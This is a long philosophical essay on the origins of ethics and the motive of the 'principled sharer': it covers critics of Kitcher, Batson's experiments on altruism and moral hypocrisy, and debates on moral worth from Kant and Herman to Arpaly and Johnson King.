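In 2012 *Analyse & Kritik* published commentaries on the book together with Kitcher's replies. In one of them, *Deus Ex Machina*, O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues doubt that people arrived at the first rules by sitting down and discussing them. They cite work in evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how strategies spread through a population, which shows that regular patterns of behaviour can arise from repeated dealings without any agreement. For example, people who keep meeting on a narrow path may all end up passing on the left, though nobody proposed it.

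They also think much early cooperation had little to do with altruism. Everyone may join a hunt, for example, because everyone gets more meat that way. They would therefore describe the original function of ethics more broadly, as something like promoting social coordination. They also complain that Kitcher stretches "altruism failure" to cover almost anything that goes wrong in a group, even a person's failure to develop her own talents.

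Kitcher grants that "nice behaviour" may have spread without explicit rules. But he wants to explain how people came to judge their behaviour by rules, as early written records show they were doing 5,000 years ago. He distinguishes conforming to a rule from following one. People who have drifted into passing on the left conform to a rule, but explaining their behaviour does not explain how anyone came to think they ought to do it. He adds that altruism failures persist despite all our present rules and habits of coordination, so earlier coordination is unlikely to have eliminated them.

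Kitcher is less convincing when he applies the term to breakdowns in coordination and broken commitments, which he says typically stem from a lack of responsiveness to others. Two considerate hunters might each leave the band's only spear for the other to carry, and both arrive without it. They were responsive enough, but they still needed a rule about who brings the spear. Kitcher's "typically" allows for such cases, but they give people a reason to adopt rules other than a shortage of altruism.

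O'Connor and colleagues also accuse Kitcher of treating punishment that an animal merely expects as if it were punishment the animal thinks it deserves. An ape that leaves food alone because a stronger ape will bite it has learned what will happen, but this doesn't show that it thinks it would deserve the bite. They agree with Kitcher that there is no special ethical point of view, but they still want to know how anyone came to think of an act as wrong. The objection barely weakens his account of why people shared, since fear of a bite can make an animal share. It is more serious for the claim that the earliest stage was already rule-following, because the ape may only be avoiding pain, without representing any rule.

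Baurmann (2012), in *The Golden Age of the Campfire*, also questions whether the first norms began as Kitcher supposes. Kitcher takes Baurmann's main point to be that a group needs considerable social skill before it can decide anything together. Kitcher replies that limited altruism made group discussions possible as well as necessary, but he admits that his account of how normative guidance arose was probably too simple.

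Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, argue that normative guidance is much older than Kitcher allows. Kitcher suggested that the ethical project began at least 50,000 years ago, with full language. They reply that people could not have developed language without norms, since even a simple language is useless unless speakers mostly tell the truth, and lying is often tempting. They argue that toolmaking needed norms too. Our ancestors took about a million years to add a handle to the hand axe, which Braddock and Rosenberg attribute partly to the lack of any arrangement for preserving good ideas. Somebody who spends his days improving axes needs others to feed him, and his discoveries may be lost with his family unless he teaches other people's children. They suggest that shared childcare, which gave adults time to forage and to teach, was an early source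 of these norms.

Kitcher is willing to accept an earlier date, and points out that he meant 50,000 years as a minimum. He denies that these problems are separate from altruism failure, because neighbours who let the toolmaker go hungry are failing to respond to what he plainly wants. Altruism failure therefore stays at the centre of his account, but only in the broad sense that O'Connor and colleagues objected to.

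### Did sympathy do most of the work?

Sterelny thinks Kitcher gives rules credit that belongs to feelings. On his view, people became cooperative because sympathy and trust grew stronger, and explicit rules arrived late and did a great deal of harm. He thinks the chimpanzees' basic problem is that they can't control their impulses, which wrecks their own plans as well as everyone else's, rather than altruism failure. "Chimps need Ritalin not normative guidance", he writes. Our ancestors may have gained self-control partly by making stone tools, which takes patience and brings benefits only later.

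Kitcher also denies that cooperation must come from either selfishness or altruism. When he walks up a hill with his partner, he wants to walk, partly because they are doing it together, so he isn't doing her a favour. Children who play together come to enjoy doing things with others without anyone commanding them to.

Kitcher imagined a female who finds a carcass and calls her young to it instead of eating it all. He thought instinct or emotion could not easily explain this, because she seems to recognise that she could share the food and to prefer sharing it. Sterelny replies that she might have learned to do this through simple association. At first she lets her young take food after she has eaten her fill. They stop whining, their good mood spreads to her, and she comes to associate feeding them with pleasure, so she calls them over when she next finds a carcass.

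Sterelny finds punishment an unlikely starting point for human equality. Among chimpanzees, the strongest males usually do the punishing, to protect their privileges. Human foragers became roughly equal by uniting against bullies, which is dangerous unless each member of the alliance trusts the others not to back out. He thinks they built this trust by hunting and defending themselves together. Explicit rules became important much later, perhaps around 30,000 years ago, when people had specialised enough to disagree about what was a fair exchange between, say, a fisher and a toolmaker.

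According to Sterelny, elites took over these rules after the rise of farming. Early states spent heavily on religions which taught that the gods favoured rulers, and he doubts that so many rulers were wasting their money. A farmer who hands over much of his harvest because he believes this teaching may be following a rule sincerely. His behaviour towards the king looks altruistic, but the rule lets the king keep ignoring the farmer's hunger.

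Kitcher replies that Sterelny has exaggerated their differences. In the book, he says that rules can warp people and set groups against one another, and he gives sympathy an important part. He regrets having talked so much about rules, when stories and ideals also shape conduct, and concludes that he and Sterelny probably disagree only about how much weight each cause deserves. He goes further in the abstract of *Ethics as a Human Project*, a lecture he gave after the book. There he says his main errors were overemphasizing linguistic exchange and altruism, and that he will amend his history with ideas from Sterelny and others.

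In Sterelny's history, rules are less important to the origin of cooperation, but they still have some use. He accepts that strong temptation can overcome sympathy, but adds that nothing reliably produces altruism when the stakes are very high. He also admits that his account is probably too pessimistic.

### Do rules that keep the peace ask enough of us?

Smith accepts that rules restrain people in the way Kitcher describes, and asks how much those rules would require. Kitcher says the rules exist to remedy altruism failures. Smith argues that this can only mean failures that would interfere with cooperation, because Kitcher can't assume from the start that other altruism failures are wrong.

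The result falls well short of what many people believe, including Kitcher, who thinks it would be progress to adopt the idea that relieving pain is good wherever it occurs. But people ignore enormous amounts of animal pain and still cooperate well with one another. On Smith's reading, Kitcher can justify only a rule against ignoring pain when ignoring it would cause trouble.

Smith's other main example is the treatment of women. If men have more power than women and want to keep it, but need women's cooperation, they will concede only as much as the balance of power forces them to. The belief that women are men's equals might even help men concede less, if women who heard men profess it stopped pressing for change. Kitcher counts an ethical claim as true if the corresponding rule would survive an endless series of progressive changes. Smith concludes that, by this test, women are men's equals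 only to the extent that treating them otherwise would interfere with cooperation.

Similarly, if a weak member of a band will keep hunting with a strong one for a third of the meat, a rule that gives him a third may keep the peace as well as equal sharing does. Someone who shares on principle would say the weak member is owed half, whether or not he can make trouble.

Buchanan accused Kitcher of wavering between two functions for ethics, avoiding the social harm that altruism failures cause and remedying the failures whether or not that is the best way to avoid the harm. In his 2012 reply, Kitcher compares social tension to the symptoms of a parasitic infection. Just as a doctor has to treat the infection itself, people have to deal with their unresponsiveness to one another, not just the quarrels it causes. He could therefore say that ignoring a powerless person's wants is an altruism failure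 even if she never causes any trouble. He treats slavery this way. John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker, felt uneasy after his employer had him draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. In Kitcher's telling, Woolman began a conversation that eventually led people to recognise the neglect of slaves' desires as an altruism failure.

But Kitcher's reason for treating the cause depends on how early humans lived. Members of a small band all needed one another, so they could not solve the problem without attending to everyone's wants. Where one group can safely oppress another, Kitcher needs a different reason for including the weaker group.

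Smith would use Kitcher's history to explain why people have the rules they do, but not to justify what they ought to do. For that, he prefers a theory in the spirit of Kant, on which every agent has reason to help others and not to interfere with them, because an ideally rational agent would want to. On that view, a person could follow every rule her society needed for stable cooperation and still treat someone wrongly.

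## Is acting on a principle altruism, selfishness or neither?

The principled sharer gives a stranger five of her ten dollars because she believes equal sharing is right. Kitcher leaves people like her unclassified in footnote 11. Other writers have classed such motives as altruistic, ultimately selfish, or neither. To choose between these answers, we need to know what she ultimately wants.

People can follow the same rule for different reasons. One person shares equally because she thinks it makes others better off, and she would drop the rule if she found that it didn't. Her ultimate desire is altruistic, and the rule is a means. Another shares equally to escape a bad conscience, so her ultimate desire is for her own comfort. A third person's motive is harder to classify because she wants to do what the rule requires for its own sake. The psychologist Daniel Batson calls this motive "principlism".

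### Is a moral motive a form of altruism?

Some philosophers use "altruism" for moral motivation in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Thomas Schramme (2017), who described altruism as the capacity to take the moral point of view and act accordingly. In this sense the principled sharer is clearly an altruist, but the carer may not be, since she may help out of affection without asking what is right.

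This puts people who want different things under one name, though it may be only a choice of words. An examiner might fail a friend's paper because it deserves to fail. There is no quota of passes, so no other candidate gains. She wants to mark fairly, even though it makes her friend worse off. On the standard philosophical account, an altruist has an ultimate desire for another person's well-being, and the examiner is not acting on such a desire. The principled sharer has the same kind of motive as the examiner, although in this case fairness happens to give somebody five dollars.

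Some principles are harder to separate from altruism because they are about welfare. Batson's examples include the utilitarian principle of the greatest good for the greatest number, and anyone who wants to uphold it must want people to be well off. We could test whether such a person also has an altruistic desire by asking whether she would still care how others fared if she came to think the principle was mistaken. If she wouldn't, she cared about them only because of the principle.

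### Batson's four motives

In *Four Motives for Community Involvement*, Batson, Ahmad and Tsang (2002) imagine advising a mayor who wants the townspeople to do more for the common good. They distinguish four motives by their ultimate goals and ask how far the mayor could rely on each.

| Motive | Ultimate goal | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Egoism** | One's own welfare | Powerful, easy to arouse, takes many forms | Serves the community only as a means or by accident |
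| **Altruism** | The welfare of one or more other individuals | Powerful, and may spread to the group they belong to | May reach only those for whom one feels empathy; serves the community only as a means or by accident |
| **Collectivism** | The welfare of a group | Powerful, and aims directly at the common good | May stop at one's own group |
| **Principlism** | Upholding a moral principle, such as justice | Aims at a universal and impartial good | Often seems weak, and easy to rationalise away |

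A student who volunteers at a nursing home to improve her résumé may not come back after the first visit, because one visit is enough to list it. Altruism can be just as unreliable a motive for serving the community. A father who organises a baseball team because his daughter wants to play may lose interest when she takes up tennis. But concern for one person sometimes extends to a group. Batson and colleagues report that researchers improved people's attitudes to the homeless, and even to convicted murderers, by getting them to feel empathy for one member of the group.

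Collectivism doesn't depend on knowing or liking anyone in particular, but people usually care most about groups they belong to. When people thought of AIDS as a gay disease, many outside the gay community felt little desire to help.

A principle of justice covers even people the agent doesn't like and who aren't in her group. Its weakness is that people are good at excusing themselves from it. They may forget it when following it would be against their interests, or persuade themselves that it doesn't cover these people or this situation. If the facts are ambiguous enough, they may convince themselves that they have followed it. The principled sharer would give five dollars to a stranger she disliked, but she might decide that she had earned the ten dollars and that the rule covers only windfalls.

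Batson and colleagues therefore advise the mayor to combine appeals to principle with appeals to altruism or collectivism. They think something like this happened among people who rescued Jews in Nazi Europe. Many began by helping particular people they felt compassion for, often people they already knew, and later developed a concern for justice that extended well beyond them. Altruism and principle can also conflict, and Batson has run a separate experiment in which empathy conflicts with fairness.

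### Why refuting egoism does not establish altruism

Batson is best known for arguing that empathy produces altruistic motives. In one of his experiments, students watched a woman called Elaine, who appeared to be receiving electric shocks, and the experimenter asked whether they would take her place. Some could leave if they refused, while others would have to keep watching. If students only wanted to end their own distress, those who were free to leave could easily do so without helping. But students who felt empathy for Elaine, because the researchers had led them to believe she shared their values, tended to help even when they could have left.

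Batson tested several other egoistic explanations in similar ways and thought they failed too. In 2011 he concluded by elimination that empathy produces altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this conclusion premature, because an ultimate desire that isn't self-interested need not be a desire for another person's benefit.

A student might have taken Elaine's place because she thought it unfair for one person to receive all the shocks. This explanation would also have to account for why students who felt empathy helped more. Perhaps empathy brought the principle to mind or made it seem more pressing. Batson's experiments were not designed to test such explanations. He wrote in 2011 that he knew of no clear evidence either way on whether upholding a moral principle is ever an ultimate goal.

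People might want to follow rules for their own sake even when the rules aren't moral principles. Other researchers have proposed that people acquire ultimate desires to comply with their culture's norms, whatever those norms are about. For example, a host may insist that a guest take the last portion because that is what hosts do, without thinking about morality or whether the guest is hungry.

Some helping may not come from an ultimate desire. The encyclopedia cites a proposal by Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping brought rewards in the past, and continue even when there is no reward. They think other helping is an innate response that served our ancestors well. If all help that wasn't egoistic came from habits and innate responses, egoism and altruism would both be false. A trained agent that splits whatever it receives purely out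 of habit would be an example of helping without an ultimate desire.

The same reasoning makes it hard to show that anyone acts from principle. Someone who gives half her money to a stranger may do it for the stranger's sake, for her own or from habit, and we would have to rule out all three before concluding that she ultimately wanted to be fair.

### Is she buying a good conscience?

The egoist will say that the principled sharer pays five dollars to feel good about herself or avoid feeling bad. According to John Aubrey's *Brief Lives*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, Thomas Hobbes once gave alms to a beggar and explained that the gift relieved his own distress as well as the beggar's. John Stuart Mill thought society should instil a conscience in people, and he described conscience as a pain that comes with violating a duty. A person who keeps a rule only to avoid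 this pain is acting egoistically, even if nobody else will ever know whether she kept it.

Economists have a similar idea in "warm glow", the satisfaction that people get from the act of giving. The economist James Andreoni gave it a standard form in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). In his model, a donor's satisfaction is

U = U(x, G, g)

where x is what she spends on herself, G is the total that a cause receives from everybody, and g is her own gift. A pure altruist cares about x and G. She wants the cause to have money but doesn't mind who gives it. Someone who gives only for the warm glow cares about x and g. Andreoni's "impure altruist" cares about all three.

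Pure altruists and donors who also enjoy giving should respond differently to taxes. Suppose a woman gives $50 a year to a shelter, and the government then taxes her $10 and gives it to the shelter. If she is a pure altruist and nobody else changes what they give, she will cut her gift to $40, which leaves the shelter's income and the money she has left for herself unchanged. If she also enjoys giving, she will cut her gift by less than $10, because paying a tax doesn't give her the same pleasure.

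But a woman who believed she had a duty to give $50 of her own accord might also refuse to cut her gift by the full $10. Her choice would show that she cared about more than the shelter's income, but not whether she wanted a pleasant feeling or to do her duty. The symbol g means only that her own gift matters to her. Andreoni allowed that guilt and social pressure might be among the reasons people give.

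A desire can also mention oneself without being selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that some desires are hard to classify, such as my desire that I be the one to relieve my friend's suffering. The principled sharer may similarly want *her own* division of the money to be fair. This desire is partly about her, but it isn't obviously for her own benefit, since acting on it might cost her five dollars and bring her no pleasure.

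We could test the egoist's explanation by offering her a harmless pill that would make her feel exactly as good about keeping the ten dollars as about sharing it. If she wanted only the feeling, she should take the pill and keep the money. If she refused because she still thought keeping the money was wrong, the feeling was not her ultimate goal. No such pill exists, but Batson offered people something similar, a chance to look fair without giving anything up.

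### The coin-flip experiments

*In a very different voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports the first three of these experiments. Each of the 80 participants, all female undergraduates, had to assign one of two tasks to herself and the other to another participant. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and brought no reward.

The first study did not mention morality. Of the 20 women who took part, 16 gave themselves the better task, but only one said afterwards that this had been the moral thing to do.

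In the second study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin as a moral way to decide. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten then gave themselves the better task. If ten people flip a fair coin and abide by the result, the chance that at least nine win is about 1 in 93 (11/1,024). Some of these women almost certainly ignored the coin or changed what the result meant.

The researchers could not tell which women had cheated. Of the ten, we would expect about five to win honestly and five to lose, but only one gave the better task away. The honest winners' choices don't show whether they would have accepted a loss. The result therefore suggests that most of the losers cheated, but the evidence comes from only about five people.

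In the third study, participants could let the experimenter assign the tasks instead. They were significantly more likely to accept the experimenter's assignment when it gave them the better task.

A woman who didn't care about fairness had no reason to flip the coin, and one who wanted to be fair would have followed the result. Batson thinks many participants wanted to appear fair and still get the better task, a motive he calls "moral hypocrisy". It is a form of egoism, because the hypocrite uses fairness as a means to a good reputation or a good opinion of herself. He contrasts it with "moral integrity", the desire to actually be moral.

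Batson and Elizabeth Thompson discuss a kinder explanation in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*. A woman might sincerely want to be fair and intend to abide by the coin, but give up when it goes against her and she sees what she would lose. They call this "overpowered integrity" and say they found evidence of it as well as of hypocrisy.

A later paper, *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, reports three dictator-game studies with 256 participants in all. In the third, people were willing to let a supposedly fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result. This counts against overpowered integrity as a general explanation, because people who sincerely intended to obey the coin should have been just as willing to use a coin whose result they couldn't fudge.

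The researchers concluded that hypocrites know what they are doing and want to impress others. Batson thinks they often deceive themselves too. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways people might do this. They might misperceive what they did as moral, or they might avoid comparing it with their moral standards. Two of the studies found that avoidance was important. A woman who flips a coin and then takes the better task may remember that she flipped it and not dwell on how it landed.

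Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, tested less damning explanations. One was that participants might have cheated because social standards were not prominent enough in their minds. Another concerned earlier studies, in which people who took the better task after flipping a coin rated their conduct as more moral than people who took it without flipping. The higher ratings might have come from people who won the flip honestly. The researchers found no support for either explanation.

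*Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants?* makes a more basic criticism. In Batson's experiments, one person could get the better task only if the other did not. The paper argues that two kinds of moral norm apply in such situations, and that researchers who overlook one will mistake moral behaviour for egoism. For instance, a participant may think that when somebody has to do the dull task, she is entitled to look after herself, and that giving up the better task would be generous but not required. If so, she did not violate her own moral standards by taking it.

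This is a reasonable account of someone who just takes the better task. It fits less well with someone who flips a coin and ignores the result, because she chose a procedure that treats both people equally and then did not follow it. Also, only one participant in the first study was willing to call her own choice moral, though the others may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

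*Moral masquerades* (Batson, 2008) sums up Batson's experiments as having found considerable evidence of hypocrisy and little of integrity. The experiments show that many people cheat when cheating is easy and they have something to gain, but not that nobody wants to be fair for its own sake. The principled sharer, if she exists, is the person who loses the toss and takes the dull task even though she could have cheated unnoticed. She may be rarer than people's opinions of themselves suggest, but her motive would still be neither egoistic nor altruistic.

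### What a desire is about and where it came from

So far we have classified motives by what people ultimately want. Piccinini and Schulz (2018) argue in *The Ways of Altruism* that we should also ask how people came to want it. A desire may be about the agent's own good, somebody else's, or neither, and the mechanism that produced it may itself be egoistic or altruistic.

They define egoistic and altruistic mechanisms by their evolutionary history. A mechanism is egoistic if natural selection favoured it only because it increased its possessor's own reproductive success. Their main example is learning from rewards, which even sea slugs can do. A mechanism is altruistic if natural selection favoured it at least partly because it increased the reproductive success of others. An innate disposition to want to soothe a crying baby could be an example.

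An agent who desires somebody else's good for its own sake is a "nonclassical" altruist if the desire came from an egoistic mechanism, and a "classical" altruist otherwise. Piccinini and Schulz suggest that soldiers often become nonclassical altruists. Training, discipline and combat, with their rewards and punishments, can teach a soldier to care about his comrades as he might care about his family.

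In *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (2018), Piccinini and Schulz describe nonclassical altruism as a desire to help others for the sake of the helper. The phrase "for the sake of the helper" refers to the origin of the desire, not to what the helper is trying to achieve. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to benefit himself, even though the capacity to learn from rewards may have evolved because it was good for those who had it. The investor is trying to benefit herself, so on Piccinini and Schulz's definition she is an egoist, however she came to want the money.

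Piccinini and Schulz call an agent's motivation "impersonal agency" if its ultimate desire is for neither its own good nor anyone else's. For this category, they ignore where the desire came from. Their example is a man who volunteers to fight his community's enemy because he wants adventure. He protects his neighbours, but that isn't his aim. The principled sharer belongs in the same category if she ultimately wants to be fair, whether she reasoned her way to the principle or her parents rewarded her for keeping it.

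Piccinini and Schulz say little more about this category, but with it we can work out what the trained agent would be under different assumptions about the effect of its training:

| What the training produced | Classification |
|---|---|
| An ultimate desire that the stranger be better off | Nonclassical altruism |
| An ultimate desire that the shares be equal | Impersonal agency |
| A desire for further rewards, with sharing as the means | Egoism |
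| An automatic response that represents no goal | None of these |

If the agent has only a habit, the last row applies. Piccinini and Schulz give the example of a cow, which is neither egoistic nor altruistic when it lets down its milk by reflex. They set a low standard for desires. An urge is enough, and the agent doesn't have to deliberate, but something in the agent must represent a goal.

Piccinini and Schulz point out a difficulty in training an agent to have the altruism in the first row. Rewards strengthen a desire that the agent already has, so the desire must first come from somewhere else. Parents can reward a child for giving her brother some of her cake, but the reward can strengthen her desire for him to have it only if she already sometimes wants that.

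The table's distinction between kinds of altruism also assumes an evolutionary history. It applies to a child drilled in sharing, because she inherited her capacity to learn from rewards, but not directly to a machine, whose way of learning did not evolve by natural selection. If a machine has a desire, we can still ask what the desire is about, but we can't use Piccinini and Schulz's definitions to determine whether its source was egoistic.

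## Does an act done from a rule deserve moral credit?

Even if the principled sharer's motive is neither altruistic nor selfish, she may deserve credit for giving the stranger half of her ten dollars. Philosophers say that a right act has moral worth when the person deserves credit for it because of her motive. Some think this requires acting from a sense of duty. Others think she need not be thinking about duty at all, as long as she acts because of whatever makes the act right.

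The debate is about right acts, so suppose from here on that equal sharing is the right thing to do with the ten dollars.

### Kant's shopkeeper and philanthropist

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who does what duty requires by charging everyone, even a child, the same price. He does this because it is good for business. His customers get honest service, but Kant sees no reason to think that he acts from a principle of honesty or out of love for them.

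Kant describes people so sympathetic that they enjoy making others happy, without any motive of vanity or gain. He finds their conduct amiable but denies that it has true moral worth. He gives their sympathy the same standing as the love of honour, which deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem" when it happens to do good.

Next Kant imagines that one of these philanthropists suffers a grief so great that he no longer feels anything for others. He could still help people in distress, but their distress does not move him. He tears himself out of this state and helps anyway, solely because it is his duty. Kant says his action now has genuine moral worth for the first time. He adds that a man born cold and indifferent to suffering could, by helping people from duty, find in himself a far higher worth than that of a good-natured temperament.

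Kant has a practical reason for choosing such bleak examples, though they can make him sound as if he thinks it better to help people coldly than warmly. He says we can easily tell duty from self-interest, but it is much harder to tell whether someone acts from duty when he also has a direct inclination to do the same thing. If the philanthropist loses his sympathy and still helps, we can see that duty was enough to move him.

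Kant also thinks nobody can feel love on command. He reads the scriptural command to love one's enemies as a command to help them from duty, which people can do even for those they strongly dislike.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a compassionate person wants more than the pleasure of helping, since he would turn down a machine that gave him greater pleasure without helping anyone. His compassion is admirable, but Kant would say that it still lacks the motive of duty. A man who adores children might take a stranger's sick child to the hospital because he enjoys the child's company. Refusing would be wrong, but that isn't part of why he goes.

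According to the encyclopedia, this criticism of the man is fair, but people often help when they have no duty to. A novelist might give up writing time to read to blind people because she wants them to enjoy books as she does. It seems wrong to say that her motive has no moral worth just because she is not obliged to do it. Kant also overlooks what the grieving man has lost, according to the encyclopedia. If he read to the blind from duty, he could not share a love of literature he no longer felt. His misfortunes may not be his fault, but he can't respond to other people as he should.

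### Doing the right thing by luck

In a 1981 article, the philosopher Barbara Herman gave an influential explanation of what is wrong with the shopkeeper's and the philanthropist's motives. Course notes on the article from Pomona College set out her reasoning. The shopkeeper is fair because cheating would hurt his reputation, so he would cheat if he could get away with it. The philanthropist's sympathy has a similar problem. It makes him want to help somebody struggling with a heavy box, which is usually the right thing to do, but he would still want to help if the box were full of art stolen from a museum.

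When the sympathetic man does the right thing, he is lucky that the person with the box is not a thief. *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good* quotes Herman, who calls this "a fortuitous alignment of motives and circumstances". Herman allows that motives other than duty might produce right acts as regularly as we like, but an agent with such motives is not interested in whether her acts are right. Someone who acts from duty has this interest, and it explains why she does the right thing.

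Herman allows the agent to have other feelings. On her reading, the motive of duty usually works as a limit: before doing what you want, you check whether it would be wrong, and you go ahead only if it wouldn't be. The Pomona notes compare this to a wish to be economical, which may stop you from buying an expensive car. Unlike that wish, a sense of duty can also move you to act when you have no other motive.

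Many people who do their duty also want to do it for other reasons, and scholars disagree about what Kant would say of them. *Kant on duty in the groundwork* describes three positions. Richard Henson thought that an act has moral worth if duty would have been enough to produce it. Herman thinks duty must be the primary motive, the one on which the agent acts. Noa Latham doubts that a person can have several motives and be moved by only one of them, and concludes that for Kant duty must be the sole motive. Suppose the principled sharer also felt sorry for the stranger. On Henson's reading, she deserves credit if she would have shared without the pity. On Herman's, she deserves it if she shared because it was right. On Latham's, she deserves none if the pity moved her at all, and very few people would meet that standard.

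Herman's example of the thieves may be unfair to sympathy. As the Pomona notes point out, a sympathetic person might also think of the thieves' victims. A sense of duty can also lead people astray. Someone who thinks it her duty to send food to a country with a famine might send so much that she ruins its farmers.

*Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good* presses this objection further, arguing that someone can act from duty and still do wrong. Acting from duty would guarantee that an act was right only if the motive of duty were infallible. One defence of that idea, that people are never mistaken about their duties, is hard to believe. Someone who does wrong from duty has still done all that morality can require of her if she was sincere and took proper care to find out what she ought to do.

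On this view, the principled sharer still depends on luck, because her beliefs about what is right depend on it. She shares equally because she thinks it is right, but if her parents had convinced her that the older person should always take everything, she might have kept the ten dollars with an equally clear conscience. The best answer to this is a student's comment recorded in the Pomona notes. A person who badly wants to do the right thing will work hard to find out what it is, so her motive gives her some protection against false beliefs, whereas a person who only wants to help may never check whether helping is right.

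### Is duty the wrong motive?

In 1976 the philosopher Michael Stocker described a case that makes duty look much less attractive. You are in hospital, bored and recovering slowly, when a friend comes to visit. You tell him it was kind of him to come all the way across town, and he replies that he was only doing his duty. At first you think he is being modest, but as he goes on, you realise that he means it. He came because he thought he ought to, not because of anything he felt for you.

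Bernard Williams had a related worry about a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A philosopher might defend him for saving her by appealing to a principle that allows people to save their wives in such situations. But Williams thought that if the man was himself moved partly by this principle, he would have "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably have hoped that he would save her just because she was his wife, without checking whether a principle allowed it.

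These examples come from friendship and marriage, in which people want to matter to each other as individuals. The stranger in a dictator game has no such relationship with the person dividing the money. If he learned that she gave him half because she thought it was fair, he would have little reason to feel hurt. He might even prefer that motive to pity. So Stocker and Williams give good reason to think duty is a poor motive for some acts, but this doesn't mean that acting from duty never deserves credit.

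In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that good people care directly about honesty, fairness, and the welfare of their friends and children, rather than only as means to doing what is right. He calls being motivated only by rightness "a fetish or moral vice" (quoted in Zoë Johnson King's *Trying to Act Rightly*, 2018). Philosophers often call the desire to do whatever is right, under that description, a desire for rightness *de dicto*, and the desire to be fair, if fairness is in fact what makes acts right, a desire for rightness *de re*.

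Johnson King notes that many philosophers have shared Smith's intuition. Others take the milder position that wanting to do what is right, as such, is neither good nor bad. On their view, the principled sharer earns no moral credit for wanting to do the right thing.

### Huckleberry Finn

Nomy Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, argues that a person deserves credit for a right act when she does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant's shopkeeper fails this test because he sets his prices for profit, but they are right for a reason that has something to do with how he ought to treat his customers.

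Arpaly agrees with Herman that the shopkeeper's fairness is in some way accidental, and that becoming more reliable would not be enough to change this. If an invisible hand ensured that the pursuit of profit always led to right acts, the shopkeeper would never cheat anyone, but he still wouldn't deserve credit for being fair. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* because he loves scandal. That reader has chosen an excellent novel, but for a reason unrelated to its excellence.

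Arpaly then argues that wanting to do right is not enough to earn moral credit. Her example is Ron, an extremist who believes that killing people is generally acceptable but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would very much like to kill Tamara, but he holds back because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He is correct that he shouldn't kill her, but Arpaly gives him no credit because his reason for sparing her has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

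Arpaly also doesn't think that a person must want to do right to deserve moral credit. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape slavery, though he has grown up believing this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, fails to find one, and decides he must turn him in. But when he gets the chance, he finds he can't. He concludes that he is weak-willed and might as well stay a bad boy.

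The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought that Huckleberry was merely soft-hearted and could not bear to see a man in chains. If so, Arpaly says, he did something good by accident. But she reads the novel differently, and sees Huckleberry as a good boy who has been taught a false morality. On the raft, he keeps noticing that Jim is a person much like himself. They share a language, superstitions and many gaps in their knowledge, and at one point Huckleberry surprises himself by apologising to Jim. He never concludes that slavery is wrong, but he can't turn Jim in, largely because he has come to see him as a person, and Jim's being a person is what makes it right to help him.

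Arpaly thinks we meet people like this in ordinary life. A student may wave a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preach selfishness, then lose sleep helping his classmates. We usually think of him as a good person who is bad at abstract thinking.

Julia Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, similarly holds that an act has moral worth when the agent's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons why she ought to do it. She argues that this creates a problem for utilitarianism. If a rescue is right only because it increases total happiness, a woman who pulls a man out of a river because he is drowning has not acted for the reason that makes her act right. Yet it would be very strange to deny her credit. Markovits concludes that we may learn something about which acts are right by thinking about moral worth.

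### Trying to do the right thing

Other philosophers think Arpaly dismissed concern for rightness too quickly. Paulina Sliwa (2016) argues in *Moral worth and moral knowledge* that an act has moral worth when the agent does it because she is concerned to do right and knows that it is right. This accounts well for Ron. He is concerned to do right, and his belief that he should not kill Tamara is true, but it rests on a racist error and so is not knowledge. Sliwa's condition also excludes Huckleberry, who didn't know that he was doing the right thing. Arpaly could accept that concern and knowledge are together enough for moral worth but deny that they are necessary.

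Johnson King defends a more ambitious version of the Kantian view, on which an act has moral worth when a person tries to act rightly and succeeds. She describes a person trying to act rightly as someone who wants to do the right thing for its own sake, thinks about which acts are right, and does what they take to be right because it is right.

One of Johnson King's two main replies to Smith is that philosophers have been comparing the wrong cases. They compare a person who wants to do what is right but has false beliefs about what that is with a person who wants to be fair and has true beliefs about fairness. The difference in their beliefs makes the second person look better. But a person who cares about fairness can also be mistaken about what is fair, and so act unfairly while trying to be fair. Johnson King thinks the two people's motives are about equally good when both have true beliefs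 or both have false ones.

Johnson King's other reply is that what makes an act right comes in layers. Suppose that equal sharing is right because it is fair. It must be fair for some further reason, perhaps that neither person has a better claim to the money, and that may be so because neither did anything to earn it. Smith and Arpaly would praise someone for caring about fairness, which is one layer below rightness, but Johnson King sees nothing special about that layer. A person can want to be fair, whatever fairness turns out to require, just as she can want to do right, whatever that turns out to require. If wanting to do right is a fetish, it is hard to see why wanting to be fair isn't one too.

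This is a strong reply to the claim that caring about rightness is a vice. It does less to show that nobody can deserve credit for a right act without caring about rightness. Johnson King argues for that second claim separately, from the nature of deliberate action. She accepts that we would then have to change our minds about Huckleberry, because he was not trying to do the right thing and thought he was failing to do it.

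Her book *Praiseworthiness* (2025) draws on both sides. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), she says that people basically deserve praise for two things, what they care about and what they try to do about it. She takes the first idea from the tradition of David Hume, which locates a good will in a person's desires, and the second from Kant's tradition. She thinks the opposition between the two is exaggerated. People can earn "extra credit" by deliberately doing good in a way that puts what they care about into practice, and her theory of moral worth is a special case of this.

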